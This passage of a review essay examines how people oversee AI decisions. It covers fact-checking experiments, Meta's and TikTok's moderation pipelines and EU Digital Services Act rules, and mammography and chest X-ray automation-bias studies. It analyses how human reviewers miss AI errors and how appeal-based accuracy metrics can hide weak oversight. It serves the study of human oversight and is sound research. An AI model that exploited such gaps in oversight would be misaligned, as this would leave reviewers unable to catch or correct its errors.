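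*Bias in the Loop* required half its workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer values and let more errors through, a result the published abstract emphasises. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to click, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra typing seems to have made people less willing to object, much as people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Whether that matters depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

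About 1,200 of the workers had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more of its errors. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain these differences. The mix of items also favoured sceptics, because a habit of objecting helps when four in every seven values are wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same habit would produce mostly false alarms.

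Workers whose first three AI values were all wrong did not do clearly better afterwards than those whose first three were all right. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth also made no clear difference.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so they probably missed many errors because they didn't know those rules.

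### Less effort, but too little use of the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested the effect of adding AI by having people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access and gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

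In the first round, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. In the second, a new group judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order, so each person worked both with and without the estimate.

People worked less when the AI gave them an answer, which economists call effort crowd-out. In the first round, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those where it was most uncertain. This may be partly because the statements the AI is sure about are also slightly easier for people. In the second round, which offers a cleaner comparison, people spent 44.6 seconds per statement when they saw the AI's estimate and 48.3 when they did not, and they used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Most of the reduction was on statements where the AI was confident.

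People became less diligent when they saw the AI's estimate, but this did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only the information they had gathered themselves. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered that figure by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Actual accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

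Participants would have done even better by copying the AI, which was right 73.3% of the time. They relaxed because of the AI's advice yet underused it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements that first-round participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal's earlier work with professional radiologists found the reverse, so which problem matters more may depend on expertise.

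These results led to a rule for dividing the work. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of people's answers that are correct when they see that estimate. Working alone, the AI is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The rule assigns a statement to the AI when the larger of those two probabilities is greater than V(x), and to a person otherwise. At an estimate of 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%, so a person should decide. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and the AI 81%, so the AI should decide. Under this rule, people handle statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, and the AI handles the rest.

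The designer must also decide whether to show people the estimate for each statement they receive. Suppose half of these statements have an estimate of 40% and half 60%. Showing the exact figures gives the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), while telling people "50%" every time gives V(0.5). Exact figures are better if the curve of V bends upwards, as it did here. If precise estimates made people stop working, the curve could bend the other way, and showing only the average would be better.

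In the second round, accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people saw its estimate when judging the rest. Hiding the estimate gave a statistically indistinguishable 74.7%. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Involving people in the cases the AI was confident about lowered accuracy, and its advice hardly helped them with the others.

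In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. On its own, the model was right on 86.4% of statements. The rule would still give people 13.9% of statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people had to make every decision with the model's estimate in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. For these calculations, the researchers assumed that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the older one's.

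A typical first-round session lasted 44 minutes, and participants learned the right answer after every statement. Complacency that builds up over months without feedback would not show up in such an experiment.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also divided fact-checking between people and AI, using 1,918 sentences from answers written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

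Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output and a tenth saw none of it, with about 72 people in each group. The danger was over-reliance, where a person gives a wrong answer with AI help that they would have got right without it. Nobody can judge the same sentence afresh both with and without help, so researchers estimate over-reliance by comparing groups on the sentences the AI got wrong.

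Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also hurt accuracy. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from websites didn't have this problem. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%, which is not a meaningful difference. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters handled the low-confidence sentences.

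The finding of no over-reliance is less certain than the finding of over-reliance, because a small harm could easily go undetected in groups of 72. A bare verdict, for example, also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not significantly. After more practice, individual raters without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Showing evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate on them overall.

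Showing people an answer is not always harmful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where an AI had low confidence. Showing them two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, their accuracy rose 5.3 points, which could be chance. Perhaps seeing two answers made people choose between them instead of accepting one.

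### More correct answers, fewer corrections

A larger study that Jain also led, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI had lied, whether an agent's plan was dangerous and whether a factual claim was correct. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

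Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers with short reasons from Sonnet, an Anthropic model. In a third condition, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown.

These small overall changes include much larger ones on some items. On items that Sonnet alone got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its candidates. On items that Gemini alone got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. The table scales the Gemini figures to 1,000 items.

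| | Correct without help | Correct with Gemini's help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 634 items Gemini gets right | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| 366 items Gemini gets wrong | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 645 | +20 |

Total accuracy rises because the first row has more items, although people correct far fewer of Gemini's errors. Whether the help is worthwhile depends on people's role. If their answer replaces Gemini's, it is worthwhile, since 645 is better than Gemini's 634 and the unaided groups' 625. If their job is to catch Gemini's mistakes, their miss rate has risen from 64% to 78%. A lawsuit over an AI error that people failed to catch would involve an item in the second row.

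The change in total accuracy is a × g − (1 − a) × l, where a is the share of items the AI gets right, g is people's gain on those items and l is their loss on the others. For Gemini, this is 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4, a gain of about 2 points. For Sonnet, it is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, a loss of about 0.8 points. As AI systems improve, the second term shrinks and total accuracy becomes a weaker measure of how well people check the AI. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same 14.4-point loss would lower total accuracy by only 0.7 points, so an organisation that tracked only total accuracy would probably never notice it.

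The raters' mistakes also suggest that they shared a blind spot with Sonnet and were not just deferring to it. Sometimes the candidate Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who picked from the list in such cases, only 11% chose the right one in the lie-detection task, and 16% did in a task about which of two replies people prefer. The list was in random order and did not show Sonnet's ranking, so raters were not following it. The wrong answer that Sonnet ranked highest probably appealed to people too.

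On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts of its breakdown in advance, so raters who were supposed to supply missing judgements mostly reviewed finished ones.

The exact figures warrant caution because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that raters were randomly assigned. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help. "Items the AI gets wrong" also refers to the model's answers when working alone, which were not always the advice that raters saw. For some factual questions, the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy on one such set by 26.3 points, and the lack of web search may explain part of that drop. Still, both forms of help lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points on the items the AI got wrong, which is fairly convincing evidence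 of a drop, though not of its exact size.

The two studies Jain led conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both forms of help in the later study showed people the model's answers, and in the earlier study, showing verdicts with reasoning or confidence caused over-reliance. Shi and colleagues call showing evidence without answers a promising next step, but they did not test it.

Shi and colleagues did find an obstacle to dividing the work by confidence. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters could have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout. In the fact-checking study, low confidence had identified sentences that people judged better than the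 AI did. On these more varied tasks, confidence was a much poorer guide to which source to trust, and a confidently wrong answer might never reach a person.

### Advice that people can check

The clearest gains come from a study of court work. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other never responded. Before a court grants one in a debt case, a reviewer is supposed to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that assesses whether each requirement is met and shows the passages in the case file that support its answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review Los Angeles debt cases with or without it, allowing ten minutes per case.

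Students with the assistant judged each requirement more accurately, by 5.3 percentage points on average, and took 25.9% less time. When its recommendations were wrong, they caught most of the errors but did somewhat worse than students working alone. The gains from correct recommendations easily outweighed this loss, as the formula would predict for an assistant that was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement.

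In this study, students were mainly looking for mistakes by debt collectors, though the AI assistant's own mistakes could also mislead them. Those with the assistant generally caught more of the collectors' mistakes. They spotted 17 of 18 reviews in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 11 for unaided students, and 9 of 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, compared with 8. The numbers are small, and for one requirement the assisted students found one defect fewer. Any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes counted as met, so working faster may have helped as much as judging better.

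On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Checking a quoted date is probably quicker than searching 55 pages for it, which leaves students time to disagree with the assistant. But the study compared the complete assistant with no help, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the quotations. In the fact-checking experiment, verdicts shown with evidence and reasoning still misled people, though the sentences were chosen because the AI was unsure about them.

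The unaided students were also more careful than the court. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court therefore has less vigilance to lose than the students did. But reviewers with only four minutes might also accept the assistant's answers without opening the quotations.

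## Content moderation: several automated checks and a person for the remainder

No person looks at most of the posts that the largest social-media platforms remove, whereas a person in the Los Angeles court at least looks at each debt case. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments, photos and videos in the EU, not counting advertisements. Automated systems made 81% of those removals, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a higher automated share for TikTok, 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026.

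### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a town councillor on Facebook with the caption "Let's all pay her a visit tonight". This could be a threat or an invitation to lobby her. Matching software first compares the post with known violations and finds no copy. A classifier then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Feerst's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* gives the example of a platform that blocks an image automatically if the model is more than 95% confident. With a threshold like that, a person would decide on the councillor post if the classifier gave it a 70% chance of breaking a rule. Facebook's software ranks the posts waiting for review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations.

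A large language model may also check the post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models are often too slow and expensive to run on everything, so platforms typically save them for sarcasm, cultural nuance and other cases that smaller models handle badly. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to get a second opinion on some content before taking action. If the model cannot settle the case, a moderator decides. If the moderator removes the post, its author can file an appeal, which the law calls a complaint.

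How often a person makes the decision depends heavily on the rule, as Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
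| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

Spam makes up almost half of the total, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. People still make most removals for bullying and threats, where the same words can be a joke between friends or a serious warning. In one study that Kath and colleagues review, human annotators agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. Feerst argues that much of what looks like inaccuracy in moderation is disagreement about what counts as hate speech. If so, adding another reviewer will not remove that disagreement.

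Facebook's software fills the moderators' queue with posts that are likely to break a rule, whereas some filters leave reviewers with few real errors to find. The moderators' work is difficult because software has already dealt with many of the easy cases.

### What Meta and TikTok have changed

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 were mistakes. In January 2025 it announced that it would look proactively for illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also raised the confidence thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

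Requiring two layers to agree before a post comes down removes fewer harmless posts than either layer would alone, but it leaves up more violations. Suppose each layer misses 20% of violations and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless posts, and their mistakes are independent. Together they remove only 1% of harmless posts and leave up 36% of violations, because a violation stays up if either layer misses it.

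Meta's results fit this trade-off loosely. The company says mistaken removals in the US halved between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meanwhile, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (roughly, its share of what people view) rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and bullying rose by about 0.01 percentage points. Most other categories hardly changed. Meta attributes the rise in bullying to a burst of such posts in March, but the rise in graphic content partly to its own effort to reduce mistakes.

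By May 2025, Meta was also using language models to remove posts from the moderators' queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This leaves moderators more time for likely violations. However, if a model wrongly clears a violation, the post leaves the queue and even alert moderators cannot catch it there.

In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta planned to reduce human review wherever automation could do the work and to concentrate people on the most sensitive and difficult areas. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to begin "AI-first enforcement" only where a new system has consistently beaten the existing ones in all tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts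 and on reports to the police.

In one early test, the new systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The teams, which must have caught less than half of it, may have misjudged the rest or never received it. Misjudging it would be a reason to replace them for this task, but if they never received it, the test provides little evidence about their judgement.

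The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says the approach could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, but is "not without risk".

Meta and TikTok now have fewer moderators for the EU. Social Media Today reports that Meta's count fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of 2026. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). It had 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, though Drecksler notes that this was 64 more than six months earlier.

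### What moderators report

Some moderators say they distrust their AI tools rather than rubber-stamping the output. ForkLog's *Content Moderators Report 80% Error Rate in AI Systems* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with 13 moderators, 12 of whom said that AI had made their work harder. A TikTok moderator who used the name Kevin estimated that his AI tool was wrong about 70% of the time. For example, it might note a low fuel level on a car's dashboard when what mattered was the speedometer showing 200 km/h. Janerke Kaidenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said, "We don't even look at its suggestions," and put her tool's error rate at 80%.

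Correcting the labels in detail takes Kevin away from more urgent work. He also believes his corrections are training the system that will replace him.

These are the impressions of a few people, but they and the platforms' high accuracy figures could both be accurate. Suppose software decides 940 of 1,000 posts alone and gets 2.4% of those wrong. It passes the other 60 to a moderator, each with a suggestion, and 70% of those suggestions are wrong. The software is then right on 93.5% of all the posts but wrong on most of the ones the moderator sees.

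A moderator who ignores such a tool avoids copying its errors but also loses any help on the posts it labels correctly. Interviews can't establish how often either happens, or whether people who say they ignore the labels really do. That would require a controlled comparison with professional moderators.

A reviewer can also ignore an AI's verdict more easily than its summary. Kath and colleagues describe language models that condense video transcripts and long comment threads for reviewers. They also cite research in which models asked to explain toxic content often left out the offensive expressions. That research concerned data for training other systems, but a moderator who read only a summary that left them out could miss the words needed to judge the content.

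### Arguments instead of a suggestion

Users who report posts can have the same problem with AI advice as moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people look through a simulated feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal under German criminal law, and participants had to report them under the right legal provision.

One group of 150 had no AI help. A second group saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong in the version with arguments, the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments.

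When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People took longer with the arguments. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for those who saw a single suggestion.

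Plausible errors, such as suggesting the offence of incitement for a post that was really hate speech, were the most damaging. Arguments helped most with these errors. Fewer people accepted an irrelevant provision even without arguments, so arguments could improve fewer decisions.

At face value, the results show that the arguments raised accuracy by 28 points over the single suggestion when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right. The arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would be 84.7% accurate with the single suggestion and 81.6% accurate with the arguments, though the arguments would still help them catch many more of the AI's errors.

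Participants were online recruits living in Germany, not professional moderators, and each had two illegal posts to find rather than a full shift's work to do. The main comparison is between two forms of AI help, so it does not show whether either was better than no AI help. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, which leaves the effect on false alarms unclear.

Seeing arguments did not make people more restrained either. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest an improvement. The reasons people wrote for their reports were no better.

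### What the Digital Services Act requires

Much of what outsiders know about these pipelines comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires a platform to tell users why it removed their content and whether it used automated means. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how these explanations go into a public database run by the European Commission. Article 15 requires regular reports on automated moderation, including indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must also break down the accuracy indicators by language.

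The Act does not set a minimum number of moderators. Virkkunen confirmed this in January 2025 in a reply about changes at TikTok (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*). Platforms may moderate automatically, but they must be open about it, enforce their rules diligently and handle complaints effectively.

Once a user complains, human involvement is compulsory. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It sets no minimum review time and does not specify what staff must examine. An employee who confirms an automated decision in three seconds arguably keeps it from being solely automated, though courts and regulators might well expect more. Data protection law has its own tests for whether human involvement is real.

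These duties fall on the platform, not on the moderator who made the decision, and the platform faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. On October 24, 2025, The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* reported the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked an easy way to flag illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* adds that the finding, which does not establish a breach, also covered Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions.

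### Would the figures reveal a rubber stamp?

If the people who handle complaints always confirmed the machine, hardly any content would come back. Facebook's figures rule out anything so extreme. It restored 786,034 items after 2.25 million complaints, or 35%. For nudity, where automation made 94% of the removals, the figure was 55%. (Some restorations relate to complaints from an earlier period, so these shares are approximate.)

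The figures do not show who restored the content. For cybersecurity violations, restorations came to 94% of complaints, which looks more like someone undoing a faulty rule in bulk than tens of thousands of separate judgements. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours, while legal notices from users, which Meta says people review by hand, took 9.2 hours on Facebook. Complaints may be easier to decide, or reviewers may reach them sooner, but software settling many of them would also explain the speed.

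A partial rubber stamp would be much harder to detect, because the platforms use appeals to measure the machine's accuracy. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. Leaving aside correct removals that it reverses, this rate is e × a × r, where:

- e is the share of automated removals that are wrong.
- a is the share of wrong removals that users appeal.
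- r is the share of those appeals in which the reviewer corrects the mistake.

Suppose 10% of the machine's removals are wrong, users appeal half of those, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong removals that users appeal. Reviewers then overturn 4% of all removals. If they stop paying attention and correct only 20%, the overturn rate falls to 1%, and the machine appears to have become more accurate. The rate would also fall to 1% if reviewers stayed attentive and the machine's error rate dropped from 10% to 2.5%.

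Meta concedes that it does not reverse every error and that not every restoration corrects one, but it still treats the restoration rate as an approximate indicator of accuracy. The rate was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook content, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is lower than the figure for any single language, presumably because it includes accounts and other items that Meta seldom restores.

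A low rate may not mean the machine did well. Irish had a rate of 6.3%, but Meta listed no reviewers for the language. Spanish had a rate of 20.6% and 3,045 reviewers, many of whom also handle content from outside Europe. The Irish rate might be low because the machine made few mistakes, few users appealed, or nobody recognised the mistakes.

TikTok's figures have the same weakness. In September 2023, TikTok (2023) called the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of its automated moderation. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, according to Social Media Today, TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If TikTok still relies on appeals, a wrongful removal that nobody challenges counts as correct. The lower second figure does not necessarily mean more mistakes. TikTok's removal total for that period included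 comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and the two percentages may also measure different things.

Meta also publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of all removals that were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. This is a better guide to wrongful removals than the overturn rate, but the figures combine decisions by machines and people and do not separate out appeals.

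It also leaves out the violations that stay up. Meta estimates those by measuring prevalence, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI will now help with the measurement. If the AI that measures and the AI that enforces miss the same violations, those violations will be missing from the statistics too.

An outside reviewer provides a more independent check. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a certified body that hears disputes about platforms' decisions, including decisions to leave content up. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that, between April 2025 and March 2026, the body overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left up reported hate speech. The figure was 83% for TikTok and 61% for Facebook.

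Facebook's own complaint system reverses such decisions far less often. In the first half of 2025, people complained 1.9 million times that Facebook had left up ordinary content they had reported, and it removed the content in about 10% of cases. The contrast is suggestive, but people who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most, and Facebook's figure covers every kind of violation. Facebook received only 491 decisions from all outside bodies in those six months. They reversed Facebook in 295 cases, and Meta says it implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes.

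A direct test would be to have experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints without seeing the earlier verdicts. Meta already audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers, so it could probably do this at little extra cost. If it published separate results for removals that began with a machine, outsiders could see how often human reviewers had upheld a mistaken removal.

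## Breast screening and diagnosis: AI as a second reader

Missed errors are easier to count in breast screening than in content moderation, where nobody can count the harmful posts that every layer of the system misses. A cancer that the readers overlook usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear screening result and the next appointment an interval cancer. Some are new, but *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that researchers who went back to the earlier mammogram found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases.

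### Two readers and a machine

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination. Each decides whether to clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and two radiologists decide difficult cases together at a consensus meeting. The two readers work independently in Germany, but in Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second can see the first reader's decision.

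A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading in Skåne detects about five per 1,000, so the second reader doubles the work for a modest gain. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

AI can replace one of the two readers. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's result before reading. Any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement prevents a wrong AI result from influencing a radiologist's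 first reading, but knowing that an AI will also check the image might still influence it.

AI can also sort examinations, so that people spend less time on those with a low risk score or never see them. Jeremy Wolfe, who helped run the experiment that hid cancers in ordinary screening work, estimates in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of North American women screened have cancer. If software removed the half of examinations with the lowest risk scores, that share would rise only to 0.8%, so cancers would still be very rare among the examinations radiologists read.

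AI can mark suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at. An image without marks implies that the AI found nothing suspicious, so if the AI has missed a cancer, the radiologist may miss it too (an omission error).

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on wrong advice in mammography is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

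Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but the very experienced group had only five participants, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving people's answers. The loss compared with working alone is therefore probably smaller than 37 percentage points. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, because some of the wrong suggestions made an image look more suspicious than it was.

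A later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), included the unaided comparison that this one lacked. Ten readers from the NHS's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that outlined suspicious areas. Eye trackers recorded where they looked. The AI's output was real, but the researchers had chosen many cases on which it failed, including 14 of the 40 cancers.

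On those 14 cancers, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked less actively at these images with AI, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47.

That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain so many extra misses. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because there was no outline around it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. But readers can't tell a false all-clear from a true one, so a more relaxed search should show up on both. With only six true all-clears, the study could hardly have detected it on those.

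The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers' median rate of correctly clearing the woman rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the image without the AI, compared with two with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice could also explain some of this improvement, though not the fall in performance on missed cancers.

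Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should concentrate on avoiding false all-clears, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They add that vendors shouldn't do this by having the AI mark more spots on each image. Median reading time was 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### When the AI's answer stays on file

A radiologist may also hesitate to contradict an AI if the disagreement will be on record. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* with 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists read all 90 in each of four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

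The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers chose a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" for each patient and presented it to the radiologists as an AI's. The verdict was "normal" for four patients who had cancer and "abnormal" for eight who did not, making 12 errors in all. The researchers varied whether they said the verdict would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box marked the suspicious area.

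| Session | Cancers missed after a false all-clear | Unneeded scans after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The no-AI row covers the same 12 patients. Wrong advice clearly made radiologists less accurate than they were alone, although correct advice on the other 78 patients made them more accurate.

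The effect of keeping the record is less certain. Radiologists ordered more unneeded scans when they thought the AI's alarm would stay on file, and that difference is statistically significant. They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be chance. Each miss rate rests on 20 readings, because the analysis covers five radiologists and four cancers. (The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who had begun to suspect what the experiment was about.)

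Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result looks legally safer. If a radiologist overrules an alarm and the patient turns out to have cancer, the file will show that the radiologist overruled it. A radiologist who orders a scan for this reason is paying attention, but partly to their own legal risk, and the patient has a scan they didn't need. No real lawsuit was possible in the experiment, so the effect in a hospital could be larger. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether the fear of liability is justified.

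This complicates Dratsch's suggestion, in RSNA's account, to make people feel accountable for their own decisions. Keeping the AI's result on file increases accountability, but it may also make disagreement feel riskier. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a line about every disagreement so that a department can learn where its AI fails. Such a log would be useful for audits, but it is an open question whether it would make radiologists more willing to disagree.

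Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, even though the AI had called the images with those cancers normal and so had not drawn boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left radiologists more effort for the unmarked ones. But the box results are harder to interpret because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time.

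### The MASAI trial

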